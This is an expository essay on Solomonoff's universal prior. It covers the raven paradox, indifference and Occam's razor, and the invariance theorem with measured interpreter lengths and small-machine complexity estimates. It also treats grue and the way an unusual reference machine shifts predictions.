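Solomonoff's construction covers laws that would otherwise have to be given prior weight one at a time. Someone who reserves a share of the prior for "all ravens are black" still has to decide about "none are", "exactly half are" and countless others. Hutter gives every computable fraction θ the weight 2^(−K(θ)), where K(θ), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Not every real fraction can have a positive weight, because there are too many of them to list. The universal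 prior weights every computable sequence in the same way, including those with no stable frequency. This is an advance on Hintikka, whose laws concern only which kinds of things exist. However, any other prior that gives positive weight to all programs that print endless sequences would confirm the same laws. Program lengths affect how much evidence each law needs.

### How fast the doubt shrinks

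On a universal machine, confidence in a law grows much more slowly than in the toy example. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, show that the remaining doubt shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero. This happens because an exception can come very late in the sequence and still have a short description. A program that prints 10^(10^100) ones and then a zero is not much longer than one that prints ones forever, and no feasible number of observations will refute it. The toy machine has no such programs. Hutter's simpler prior also avoids the problem, since under it doubt about the law falls as 1/(n + 2).

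The same programs make the next-case predictions uneven. Hutter proves that after n ones the probability of a zero is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, so it jumps whenever n has a short description. Rathmanner and Hutter note that a zero is more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. Hutter thinks this caution is not absurd, since people expected software to fail on 1 January 2000, and says an observer who has lost count would average out the jumps. These points make the predictions seem less odd, but they don't make the law easier to confirm, because the distant exceptions keep their weight. If one defends this slowness on the grounds that observing a thousand ravens is very little evidence about the 10^100th, then the universal prior supports a strict law over an infinite domain only slightly better than common sense would, and its advantage over c* is mainly the starting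 weight it gives the law.

### Ravens

"All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". The philosopher Jean Nicod proposed that an F that is G supports the law that all Fs are G. A green apple therefore supports the second statement, and if equivalent statements have the same support, it supports the first as well. Carl Hempel made this paradox famous in 1945. The standard Bayesian reply is that the apple does support the claim that all ravens are black, but only by a tiny amount, because non-black things vastly outnumber ravens. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists the paradox among the open problems of universal induction.

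Rathmanner and Hutter record each object with one of four symbols, which show whether it is black and whether it is a raven. They show that if the data come from any computable source that never produces a non-black raven, then with probability 1, M's probability that none will ever appear tends to 1. The objects need not be independent draws from a fixed population. This result does little to resolve the raven paradox. Every Bayesian who gives the law a positive prior expects, with probability 1, to become certain of it if it is true, and dominance extends this guarantee to all computable sources. The result does not distinguish how much a black raven supports the law from how much a green apple does. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that they have not shown whether M gets these relative degrees of support right.

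Leike and Hutter revisited the question and found that M violates Nicod's criterion. In their example, the prior assigns 1/2 to an endless series of non-black non-ravens, 1/4 to endless black ravens, and nearly 1/4 to one black raven followed by endless non-black ravens. The small remainder goes to a universal mixture, which makes the whole prior universal. The law that all ravens are black starts with a probability of at least 75%. Observing a black raven rules out the first hypothesis and lowers the law's probability to about 50%.

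They also prove that, on any universal machine, the law's probability falls infinitely often along every computable sequence that contains no non-black ravens, even one made up entirely of black ravens. This happens because of the missing probability described earlier. A program that stops printing never prints a non-black raven, so its weight counts towards the law until the next object appears and rules the program out. With Solomonoff's normalised prior, the law's probability falls only finitely many times along such a sequence.

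Leike and Hutter conclude that Nicod's criterion is at fault, and they cite an example by the statistician I. J. Good. One possible world contains 100 black ravens and a million other birds; another contains 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world. If the two worlds were equally probable beforehand, picking a black raven therefore lowers the probability that all ravens are black from 50% to about 9%.

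Good's example does refute the criterion as a general rule. His observer learns from how common ravens are in each world. Under M, however, the law's probability falls infinitely often because some programs stop, and normalising M removes this effect. Under the normalised prior, every object after a certain point in a computable sequence that satisfies the law raises the law's probability, so from that point green apples again confirm it. Nobody has shown that they raise it less than black ravens do.

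### Laws in first-order logic

M assigns probabilities to sequences of observations, so in the general case Rathmanner and Hutter confirm only that every raven in the sequence is black. A raven that nobody ever observes could still be white. Li avoids this gap by applying the prior to a formal language like Carnap's, which includes the words "all" and "some". The names a₁, a₂ and so on cover every individual, and the machine's output gives each one's kind in turn. Li gives each finite state description its normalised universal probability. The probability of "every x is φ" is then the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n individuals are all φ.

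Li proves that the law "all ravens are black" has a positive prior if it holds in some computable universe. Its probability also tends to 1 as the evidence grows to cover more individuals, provided none of them is a non-black raven. As before, this convergence needs only the positive prior. The construction gives up the symmetry that Carnap thought logic supported most firmly, because swapping two names changes the order of the sequence and can change its probability. Li leaves relations between individuals, such as "heavier than", for future work.

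A suitably random sample of individuals cannot bring the law's probability to 1 if it leaves infinitely many individuals unchecked, although Li also claims that it can. Some program makes a single unchecked individual an exception and everything else conform. That program agrees with every observation in the sample and keeps its positive weight, so the law's probability stays below 1 by a fixed amount. Li's proof shows at most that the next sampled individual will almost certainly conform, a result already available with c*.

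### Old evidence

Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades before general relativity explained it. If evidence E is already certain, then P(h | E) = P(h) for any theory h, so E apparently cannot support the new theory. A Bayesian also has to find a prior for a theory that was not among the hypotheses originally considered.

Hutter argues that the universal prior formally solves both problems. It includes every computable hypothesis h from the start, with a weight of 2^(−K(h)) that doesn't depend on when someone thinks of h. One can therefore compare the probability of h with and without E, whether h or E was discovered first. He adds that a theory fitted to E must be at least as complex as E, so the prior gives it a correspondingly low weight. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of the epicycles that ancient astronomers added to keep circular orbits around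 the Earth.

The first part works for an ideal reasoner, though any fixed prior over a complete list would work equally well. It doesn't cover the situation of actual scientists. Einstein learned in 1915, by doing the mathematics, that his theory yields Mercury's motion, whereas an ideal reasoner would already have known the consequences of every theory.

Hutter's argument about cheating also needs a correction. Any theory that fully determines E, including an honest one, must be at least about as complex as E. The penalty on a fitted theory is the extra length it needs to store the data when a shorter theory yields the same data. This penalty depends on the reference machine, because someone who already knows E can choose a machine with E built in, on which the fitted theory is short. The penalty therefore works only if the choice of machine does not depend on the evidence.

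## Indifference over programs and Occam's razor

A universal prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. In 1964 Solomonoff defended this rule with two old principles. He applied the principle of indifference to the input of a universal machine, and he appealed to Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. He took the simplest hypothesis to be the one with the shortest description. The principle of indifference was already distrusted because its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities, and nobody had justified the razor by showing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

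### Rival partitions

Suppose an observer knows nothing about ravens and wants a prior for θ, the fraction that are black. Indifference suggests treating all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The next raven is then black with probability 1/2.

A second observer, equally ignorant, asks how likely it is that two ravens picked at random are both black. This probability, q, equals θ², so anyone who knew q or θ could work out the other. If she treats all values of q as equally likely, she assigns probability 2/3, the average of √q, to the next raven being black.

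Hutter makes the same point with a square root and adds a case where the observers differ only in their colour categories. Someone who records ravens as black, white or coloured may be indifferent among all ways of dividing the population into those groups, and would then assign probability 1/3 to the next raven being black.

| Indifferent about | Next raven is black | Most ravens are black | Next is black, after 10 of 10 |
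|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 11/12 |
| q = θ² | 2/3 | 3/4 | 12/13 |
| Shares of black, white and coloured | 1/3 | 1/4 | 11/13 |

Statisticians have found partial remedies. Harold Jeffreys's rule gives the same prior whether one starts from θ or from q, but its predictions still change when "not black" is split into two colours. Among the standard priors for such problems, Hutter finds only one that treats all colours alike and is unaffected by any regrouping. Under that prior, after a single black raven the next is certain to be black, as in Carnap's system at λ = 0.

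### Indifference about the input

Solomonoff considered all inputs of a given length equally probable because there is "no a priori reason to prefer one rather than the other" (quoted in Sterkenburg, 2015, *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*). Each of the 2^n inputs of length n therefore has probability 2^(−n).

Indifference about the observed data would make all output strings of a given length equally probable. Carnap rejected this measure because its user never learns from experience. A machine that receives random coin tosses as input and copies them to its output produces this measure. A universal machine given the same coin tosses produces a prior that allows learning from experience, because regular strings have short programs and most irregular strings do not. The learning therefore comes entirely from how the machine translates inputs into outputs.

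The universal prior again depends on a partition, because the machine determines which hypotheses have programs of the same length. On the toy machine, swapping the outputs of two programs changed the predictions, even though every input kept the same probability.

Hutter nevertheless claims that, for a fixed machine, the universal prior avoids the problem with θ and q. He gives each computable value of a parameter θ the weight 2^(−K(θ)). Adding a short squaring routine to a program for θ produces a program for q, so K(q) exceeds K(θ) by at most about the length of that routine. A square-root routine likewise limits how far K(θ) can exceed K(q). The weights of one hypothesis under the two descriptions can therefore differ by at most a factor of 2^c, where c is about the length of the longer routine. Similarly, when hypotheses are regrouped, the total weight of all those about black, white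 and coloured ravens that agree on the share of black ones equals the weight of that share in the two-colour description, up to a constant factor.

The constant may be large. Hutter considers 100 a reasonable size for an additive constant, and a difference of 100 bits in K changes the weights by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. No column in the table of ravens varies by more than a factor of three. Such a guarantee allows much larger disagreements than the ones that discredited indifference.

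It does exclude disagreements that grow without limit. Compared with indifference about θ, indifference about q multiplies the density at each value of θ by 2θ. This factor approaches 0 as θ does, so no constant bounds the disagreement for every value. Under a simple conversion, Hutter's weights can differ by at most a constant factor. If the conversion takes a long program, the permitted factor is correspondingly larger.

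### The representation theorem

The equivalence between program priors and mixtures, described earlier, does not require a fair coin. The result comes from Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, and Sterkenburg extended it to any source of random input that is computable and continuous. A source is computable if a program can calculate the probability of any finite string to any desired precision, and continuous if every infinite sequence has probability zero. A coin that lands 1 with probability 0.9 meets both conditions.

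The representation theorem states that three classes of priors are identical:

- the priors that universal machines produce from fair coin tosses;
- the priors that universal machines produce from any other continuous computable source, whichever one chooses;
- the mixtures of all lower semicomputable semimeasures with computable positive weights.

The one restriction is that, if a source never produces certain strings, one must exclude universal machines that use those strings as codes for other machines.

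A biased coin can replace a fair one because a machine can remove the bias. The machine reads the tosses in pairs, writes 0 for 01 and 1 for 10, and skips 00 and 11. With the coin above, 01 and 10 each have probability 0.09, so the bits it writes are fair. If the machine passes these bits to a universal machine U, the biased coin produces exactly M_U.

However, the combination of converter and U is not universal. For example, no prefix can make it copy an endless run of zeros, because the converter discards them. Sterkenburg's proof therefore builds a new universal machine. It gives each simulated machine a set of new codes whose total probability under the biased coin equals the old weight, and then adapts the simulated machines to biased input. Continuity makes the first step possible because long inputs then have arbitrarily small probabilities, which can add up to any required weight.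 If a source instead produced endless zeros half the time, the machine's output on that input would have a probability of at least 1/2 under any choice of codes.

Under the biased coin, inputs of the same length no longer all have the same probability, and a longer input can be more probable than a shorter one. A string of twenty-one ones has probability 0.9^21, or about 0.109, while the single bit 0 has probability 0.1. The biased coin still yields the same class of priors as the fair coin. Sterkenburg concludes that the choice of a fair coin is "only circumstantial", and that the links with indifference and Occam's razor, insofar as they depend on that coin, are artefacts of one way of writing the definition.

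This conclusion holds for the class, but a defender can reply that every prior in it comes from some universal machine whose input is fair coin flips. One can therefore always read the prior's probabilities as description lengths on that machine. This reading remains valid, although the theorem shows that it is optional.

The trouble with this reply is that any prior can be read this way. Any probability assignment P corresponds to a code that describes x in about −log₂ P(x) bits. As Sterkenburg observes, every predictor therefore has a simplicity bias relative to some way of describing things. On this reading, Carnap's c* also implements Occam's razor, since it gives seven ones in a row a probability of 1/8, or 3 bits, and any particular string of four ones and three zeros a probability of 1/280, or about 8 bits.

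### Are the weights 2^(−K) special?

Hutter argues that giving each hypothesis ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)) in the mixture is essentially optimal. The total loss relative to ν is then at most K(ν) bits, and any other weighting that a short program can compute lowers this bound by at most a constant.

Sterkenburg answers that every universal prior can be written with weights of this quality. To see why, suppose a small mixture gives weight 1/2 to "all zeros", 1/4 to "all ones", and 1/4 to "toss a fair coin once and repeat the result forever". The last hypothesis is itself an even mixture of the other two, so dividing its weight equally between them gives them weights of 5/8 and 3/8 without changing the probability of any string. A prior over strings therefore does not determine the weight of each hypothesis.

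The same step works for the universal mixture. Its list of semimeasures contains an entry that mixes the whole list with weights 2^(−K). Dividing that entry's weight among the hypotheses it mixes gives each one at least a fixed fraction of 2^(−K), whatever the original weights were. Sterkenburg calls the claimed optimality meaningless because it does not distinguish any universal prior from the rest.

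### The argument for Occam's razor

Many writers treat the prior as a formal version of Occam's razor. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025), for example, applies the idea to language models and describes the weighting by program length as an embodiment of the razor. That description concerns what the prior does, and it is a stronger claim that the mathematics justifies the razor by showing that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

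Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, reconstructs the argument for the stronger claim from the standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. It has two premises:

1. Universal priors favour simplicity, because they give more probability to continuations that make the whole sequence more compressible.
2. Universal priors are reliable. If any lower semicomputable source generates the data, their predictions converge to that source's own probabilities, with probability 1.

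The conclusion is that predictors with a preference for simplicity are reliable. Solomonoff proved the theorem behind the second premise in 1978. Sterkenburg accepts the theorem but objects to what people infer from it.

By the representation theorem, Solomonoff's predictors are the Bayesian mixtures over lower semicomputable hypotheses. Any Bayesian mixture over a list of hypotheses is reliable if the true source is on the list, because the source's weight limits the mixture's additional loss. Solomonoff's theorem gives the same limit, using the weight that the reference machine assigns to the source. The proof requires this weight to be positive, but it doesn't matter whether the weight comes from a short program or a long one.

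On the toy machine, for example, swapping the programs for unbroken zeros and for alternation raises the upper bound on the total loss for an endless run of zeros from 1 bit to 3. The predictions still converge after the swap, even though it makes unbroken zeros more complex than alternation on that machine.

In Bayesian terms, the argument shows that a predictor that assumes a lower semicomputable source will predict well if the actual source is lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg regards this assumption, which he calls effectiveness, as the real content of Solomonoff's theory. In his 2026 chapter, he writes that dominance accounts for the reliability and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds. Wood and colleagues, including Hutter, had earlier noted that convergence requires only dominance, and asked whether the additional properties of Solomonoff's priors benefit induction.

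Dominance and simplicity are harder to separate than this suggests, because every lower semicomputable weighting favours short programs, up to a constant factor that depends on how long the weighting itself takes to specify. Suppose that a weighting gives half its weight to a hypothesis whose shortest program has a million bits. Specifying that weighting must also take roughly a million bits, since otherwise "the hypothesis with half the weight" would be a shorter description of the hypothesis. But if all the priors under consideration favour simplicity only in this loose sense, their reliability still gives no reason to choose a simpler hypothesis over a more complex one in any particular case, because the constant can reverse the order of any two.

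### Short descriptions as a way to set the weights

The better defence is that description length is a sensible, though unproven, way to choose the hypotheses' weights, which dominance leaves open. Infinitely many hypotheses cannot all have the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite, so some must get more weight than others. Program length gives a way to assign these weights without assumptions about particular subjects, such as ravens or planets. It also helps in practice, because the predictor learns quickly if the sources of its data have short programs.

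Occam's razor alone doesn't determine how steeply the weights should fall as complexity increases. The introductory guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* concedes that one could choose any decreasing function of complexity, with 2^(−K) as an example. Ten extra bits reduce a hypothesis's weight by a factor of 1,024 under 2^(−K), and by a factor of about a million under 2^(−2K). Hutter's bound cannot single out one prior, but it gives someone who wants to penalise complexity no more than necessary a reason to choose 2^(−K). It shows that no computable weighting can give complex hypotheses much more weight than 2^(−K) does across the whole list, whereas 2^(−2K) doubles the permitted loss.

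The defence also requires a machine on which to measure the lengths. A programmer can make any hypothesis short by building it into the machine, and Sterkenburg argues that advice to weigh hypotheses by simplicity is empty without guidance on which description methods are legitimate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) likewise treats language dependence as an objection only if there are no principled criteria for choosing a machine. With such criteria, a defender could identify the simple hypotheses before looking at the data.

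Even then, the prior would predict well early on only if the actual sources of data tend to have short programs on that machine. This is a claim about the world, and it is close to Occam's razor itself. Defending it on the grounds that simple theories have often succeeded in science is circular in the same way as Carnap's proposal to choose λ by its past success.

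## What the invariance theorem guarantees

When critics object that program lengths depend on the reference machine, defenders of the universal prior often reply that the choice of machine hardly matters. They cite the invariance theorem, which states that changing the machine changes an object's complexity by at most a constant that is the same for every object. Solomonoff indicated this result in 1964. Sterkenburg names Solomonoff, Kolmogorov (1965) and Gregory Chaitin (1969) as the three independent founders of algorithmic information theory, the field that studies program length.

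### The proof

Let U and V be two universal machines. Since U can imitate every machine, some prefix of c bits makes U treat the rest of its input exactly as V would. Now take the shortest program for a string x on V, which has K_V(x) bits. If U reads the prefix followed by this program, it also produces x. The shortest program for x on U can't be longer than that, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The prefix depends on U and V but not on x, so the same c works for every string. V is also universal, so it can imitate U after a prefix of c′ bits, which gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c′. The two complexities therefore never differ by more than the larger of c and c′. Each of these compiler constants is the length of an interpreter for one machine, written for the other, and one interpreter may be much longer than the other.

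A universal machine's prior dominates the prior of every machine it imitates, so here dominance holds in both directions:

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M_V(x), and likewise M_V(x) ≥ 2^(−c′) × M_U(x).

If both constants are 100 bits, the size Hutter considers reasonable, the priors may differ by a factor of about 10^30 on a string, and the total log loss of M_U never exceeds that of M_V by more than 100 bits. Assigning probability 1/2 to a bit adds one bit of loss, so the theorem allows M_U to do no better than chance on the first hundred bits of a sequence while M_V predicts all of them with near certainty.

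### Machine first or string first

The invariance theorem guarantees, for every pair of machines, a constant that works for every string. The constant's size is therefore defined only once the machines are fixed, and it does not change with the string.

Suppose the machines are fixed, with c = c′ = 100. The two complexities then differ by at most 0.1 bits per symbol for a string of a thousand bits, and by at most 0.0001 for a string of a million. Sterkenburg notes a similar result for the priors, comparing the t-th roots of the probabilities they assign to a string of t bits. For a thousand bits, these roots differ by a factor of at most about 1.07. In this sense, the choice of machine makes no difference in the long run.

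The machine can also be chosen to suit a fixed string. Let x be the text of an encyclopedia, written in bits, and let V be a machine built from U as follows. If the first input bit is 0, V prints x and halts. If it is 1, V runs U on the rest of the input. V is universal, and x has a complexity of one bit on V, while every other string is at most one bit more complex than on U.

Making x complex is just as easy. Let W be a machine that works as follows. If its input starts with 0, W runs the rest on U but stops just before it would complete x. If its input starts with a 1 followed by a million zeros, W runs the rest on U without interference. On any other input, it prints nothing. W is also universal, but every program for x on W has more than a million bits. Sterkenburg writes that when two machines are chosen after the string is given, the difference between the string's complexities on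 them can be "literally anything".

Neither machine violates the theorem, because the constant is large enough to cover the difference. For V, the first inequality gives c ≥ K_U(x) − 1, so the prefix that makes U imitate V must be long enough to describe almost the whole encyclopedia. The theorem therefore helps someone who commits to a machine and then collects far more data than the constant, but not someone who has a fixed body of evidence and wants to know how strongly it supports a hypothesis, which was the question Keynes and Carnap asked.

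### Close priors, distant predictions

Two priors can assign similar probabilities to every string while their predictions, which are ratios of those probabilities, differ sharply. On the earlier toy machine, swapping the outputs of two programs cut the probability of a second zero from 0.77 to 0.23. The priors before and after the swap agree exactly on the string 0 and differ by a factor of at most 4 on any string.

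A constant of ten bits is enough to reverse a near-certain prediction. Suppose two priors give a string x and its continuations the following probabilities, in millionths.

| Prior | x | x0 | x1 | Probability that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M_U | 1,000 | 998 | 1 | 0.998 |
| M_V | 1,000 | 1 | 998 | 0.001 |

In each row, the probabilities of the continuations add up to one millionth less than the probability of x, as a semimeasure allows. The priors assign x the same probability, but the probabilities they assign to its continuations differ by a factor of 998, which is within the limit of 2^10 = 1,024.

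The theorem does limit how often this can happen. If the next bit is 0, V loses about ten bits more than U on that one prediction, which is almost the whole difference in total loss that the theorem allows. V can't lose that much more than U again until it has offset some of the difference by predicting better than U elsewhere. But the theorem doesn't limit when the reversal happens, so it could come after a million bits on which the two priors had agreed. Sterkenburg adds that for any two universal priors there are some sequences on which their predictions never converge. A predictor can recover from a bad guess, but no comparable theorem exists for an agent whose early actions have permanent effects.

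### How long interpreters are

One can gauge the constant's size by writing interpreters and measuring their length. John Tromp invented a language suited to this in 2004. His page *Binary Lambda Calculus* describes it as a simple, concrete way to define Kolmogorov complexity. The language is based on the lambda calculus, a 1930s formalism in which every program is a function and computing means substituting arguments into functions. Its programs are strings of bits, so their lengths need no conversion. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp 2006) presents very compact interpreters for this language and a related one, and derives explicit upper bounds on complexity.

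A program in the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C code, implements Tromp's universal machine in 650 bytes, or 5,200 bits. Written in the machine's own language, binary lambda calculus, the interpreter takes only 232 bits. Part of the difference comes from C's notation, which uses eight bits for every character. The 232 bits indicate how long a full description of even a very simple universal language is, but they are not a compiler constant between two different machines, since a machine needs no prefix to imitate itself.

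Interpreters for other languages are longer. In binary lambda calculus, an interpreter for Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, takes 893 bits. LambdaLisp, an interpreter for a version of the much richer language Lisp, takes 163,654 bits. If the constant were 893 bits, one prior could give a string about 10^269 times less probability than the other.

These lengths are only upper bounds on the constants. Somebody may find a shorter interpreter, and on most strings two machines may disagree by much less than the constant allows. Still, the lengths show that 100 bits is optimistic even for some very small languages.

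With constants of this size, the theorem adds no information about short records. If a machine has a short copying instruction, a program can quote a string of n bits, so the string's complexity is at most a little more than n. The complexities of a 500-bit string on two such machines therefore cannot differ by much more than 500 bits, which is already a tighter bound than the theorem's 893.

### Tabulating small machines

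Jean-Paul Delahaye and Hector Zenil looked for evidence about short strings by running large numbers of small machines and counting what they print. Their method relies on Levin's coding theorem. Let m(s) be the probability that a universal machine, fed random bits, prints exactly s and halts. (M_U(s), by contrast, counts every output that begins with s.) The coding theorem states that

K(s) = −log₂ m(s), up to a constant that does not depend on s.

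*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) points out that this was not obvious in advance, because many long programs might together have given a string a high probability even if no short program produced it. The theorem shows that any string with a high probability must also have a short program. One can therefore estimate a string's complexity from how often it appears, although the constant in this theorem also depends on the machine.

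Delahaye and Zenil's first study, *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007), compared Turing machines with cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change at once, each according to a rule about its neighbours. They reported that the two kinds of machine produced "strongly correlated" rankings of short strings, and they hoped to define complexity for short sequences independently of any constant.

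Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, carried out a much larger count, covering all 22^10 (about 2.66 × 10^13) Turing machines with five states and two symbols. Each machine starts on a blank tape, and its output is the stretch of tape it has visited by the time it halts. They estimated m(s) as the share of halting machines that print s. They skipped seven elevenths of the machines by using left-right symmetry and removing trivial cases. Running the rest took 18 days on 25 processors.

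The researchers stopped each machine after 500 steps, since no general procedure can tell which machines will halt. This cutoff excludes some that would have halted later, including one that runs for 47,176,870 steps. Such machines seem to be rare. When the researchers ran a sample of 12.3 billion machines for up to 5,000 steps, only 50 halted after step 500.

The machines produced 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to eleven bits. Among seven-bit strings, 0000000 and 1111111 are the simplest, followed by strings such as 1111110, then the alternating strings, with strings such as 0001011 last. Most people would probably choose a similar order. The complexity values are harder to interpret. A single bit has a complexity of 2.5 bits, and the twelve-bit string 101101110011 has a complexity of about 32 bits, nearly three times its length. Soler-Toscano and colleagues explain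 that a halting machine also has to fix where its output ends, and they suggest subtracting a constant from all the values, which leaves the order unchanged.

They then compared these results with an earlier table for machines with four states. The two tables have 1,832 strings in common and rank them similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). A string's complexity differs between the tables by at most about five bits, and by at most 2.8 bits for the quarter of strings that appear most often. Soler-Toscano and colleagues offer these differences as estimates of the constant in the invariance theorem.

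That reading is generous, because the constant has to cover every string, and the largest difference among 1,832 short ones could give only a lower limit. Neither table comes from a universal machine, and both follow the same conventions for tapes, states and outputs, which one would expect to vary between reference machines. A difference of five bits also matters for prediction. If the tables differ by that much on one string and agree on another, the odds between the two strings change by a factor of about 32, enough to turn a probability of 85% into 15%.

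### Different models of computation

A more relevant test compares machines that work in different ways. In *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World*, Zenil and Delahaye (2009) sampled 2,000 three-state Turing machines, 2,000 cellular automata and 2,000 tag systems. A tag system repeatedly deletes symbols from the front of a string and adds others to the end, depending on what it deleted. The researchers cut the outputs into pieces of equal length and ranked the pieces by frequency. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the rankings.

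| Length of pieces | Turing machines and cellular automata | Turing machines and tag systems | Cellular automata and tag systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.37 | 0.044 | 0.023 |
| 6 bits | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 7 bits | 0.03 | 0.039 | 0 |

For five-bit strings, the paper gives two conflicting values for each pair, none above 0.30. Even the highest value in the table, 0.37 for four-bit strings, is weak evidence of agreement. There are only sixteen such strings, and two unrelated rankings of sixteen items would show a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in six.

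Soler-Toscano and colleagues nevertheless cite this study as showing that radically different models give reasonable and correlated rankings. They also quote Chaitin, who wrote in a report on Zenil's doctoral thesis that most reasonable formalisms give consistent measures of complexity for short sequences. The correlations in the table do not support a claim that strong.

They do not refute it either, because the test was crude. The samples were small (there are 2,985,984 three-state machines), and rank correlations are sensitive to noise when many strings are almost equally common. In the output of the cellular automata, 1111 and 0000 together make up 69% of the four-bit pieces, while each of the other fourteen makes up 1.6% to 3.3%. Small sampling errors could reorder most of that list without changing the top two. Different models may therefore agree that constant strings are simple but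 disagree, or only appear to disagree, about nearly all the others.

Machines may agree about the simplest strings even if they are not universal. *Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution* (2017) examined models of computation too weak to simulate every Turing machine. Even for the weakest of them, it attributed up to 60% of the bias towards simple outputs to algorithmic probability, which it estimated using an approximation. The invariance theorem cannot explain a bias shared by such models, because its proof requires that each machine can simulate the other.

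## How an unusual reference machine changes the predictions

On the small machines in these experiments, unbroken runs of zeros or ones were mostly among the simplest strings. The definition of a universal machine does not require this. Someone can build a universal machine on which ten zeros followed by endless ones is simpler than endless zeros, and the universal prior for that machine may then make a one more probable than a zero after ten zeros. Goodman had raised much the same difficulty against Carnap and his contemporaries before Solomonoff published his theory.

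### Green and grue

Suppose we have observed ten emeralds so far, all green. Call an object grue if it is green and was observed before the present moment t, or if it is blue and was not observed before t. The ten emeralds are then grue as well as green. If ten green emeralds support the prediction that the next one will be green, ten grue emeralds should support the prediction that the next one will be grue, which means blue.

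The predictions of Carnap's c* depend on which predicates the language contains. If "green" is the only predicate, then after ten green emeralds out of ten, the next one is green with probability 11/12. If "grue" is the only predicate, the same ten emeralds all count as grue, so the same formula makes the next one grue with probability 11/12. If every emerald is either green or blue, the next one is blue with probability 1/12 in the first language and 11/12 in the second.

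Whether "grue" is too complicated to accept depends on which words we start with. In our language, its definition mentions a time and joins two unrelated colours. But suppose somebody grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if observed before t and green otherwise. She would define "green" as "grue if observed before t, and bleen otherwise", and would find our word the complicated one.

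Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, adds that people rely on complicated predicates all the time. "At home" referred to three different places while he was in graduate school, yet anyone could safely have predicted that he would be at home at the end of the day. For centuries physicists followed Aristotle in holding that objects naturally move in straight lines below the Moon and in circles above it. Newton and others had to discover that the same laws apply in both regions, and a ban on predicates that mention places or times would have assumed this from the start.

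The same difficulty affects programs. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* gives a two-line Python program that prints zeros forever and a six-line one that prints ten zeros and then ones. Another language could have a basic printing command that produces a 0 the first ten times it runs and a 1 every time after that. Repeating this command forever prints ten zeros and then ones, while printing only zeros requires a program to count to ten and then invert the command's output. A Python user will object that the new command hides a counter, but a user of the other language can make the same complaint about Python's command. Which program is shorter depends on which operations the language treats as primitive.

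### Relabelling the toy machine

To see how this affects predictions, suppose we change what the earlier toy machine's two shortest programs print and leave its other programs alone.

| Program | First machine | Relabelled machine | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000000… | 001111… | 1/2 |
| 10 | 111111… | 000000… | 1/4 |
| 110 | 010101… | 010101… | 1/8 |
| 111, then any bits | a copy of those bits | a copy of those bits | 1/8 in total |

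On the relabelled machine, M(00) = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/32 = 0.78125 and M(001) = 1/2 + 1/64 = 0.515625. After two zeros, the next bit is therefore 1 with probability 0.515625/0.78125, or 0.66, compared with 0.03 on the first machine.

If the third bit is 0, it rules out the relabelled machine's shortest program, and the machine then gives a fourth zero a probability of 0.97. But a longer run of zeros before the switch to ones would not have prevented the error. If program 0 instead printed a hundred zeros and then ones, the machine would still give a 1 a probability of about 2/3 after the hundredth zero, because both leading programs print those hundred zeros and the odds between them stay the same.

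### The mixing lemma

The toy machine is not universal, and one might hope that universal priors behave better. A short lemma in Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, shows that they need not. Let ξ be a universal mixture and let ν be any lower semicomputable semimeasure. Choose fractions q above zero and q′ at least zero, with q + q′ at most 1. Then

ξ′ = q × ξ + q′ × ν

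is also a universal mixture.

To prove the lemma, we multiply the weight of every hypothesis in ξ by q, then add q′ to the weight of ν. The weights are still positive and add up to at most 1, and a program can still approximate them from below. Leike and Hutter state the lemma for environments that respond to an agent's actions, because they want to show how badly a universal prior can mislead an agent. The same argument works for plain sequences.

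Let ν be the hypothesis "ten zeros, then ones forever", and take the mixture 0.99ν + 0.01ξ. Suppose ξ gives ten zeros a probability of 0.1, and gives another zero after them a probability of 0.95.

| | ξ | ν | 0.99ν + 0.01ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten zeros | 0.1 | 1 | 0.991 |
| Ten zeros, then 0 | 0.095 | 0 | 0.00095 |
| Ten zeros, then 1 | at most 0.005 | 1 | about 0.99 |
| Probability of a 1 after ten zeros | at most 0.05 | 1 | about 0.999 |

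Two observers who use universal priors have seen the same ten zeros. One assigns a 95% probability to the next digit being zero, while the other assigns a 99.9% probability to it being one.

If a zero comes, ν's share falls to zero, and the second observer's predictions match the first's from then on. That one prediction adds about 10 bits to her log loss. She gave the first ten zeros a higher probability than ξ did, which had put her about 3.3 bits ahead, so she ends about 6.6 bits behind. This is log₂ 100, the most a mixture can lose relative to ξ when ξ's share is 0.01.

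A machine similar to the earlier one with a built-in encyclopedia produces almost the same prior. If its first seven input bits are all ones, it runs a universal machine U on the rest of the input. Otherwise it prints ten zeros and then ones, which gives ν a weight of 127/128, or about 0.992.

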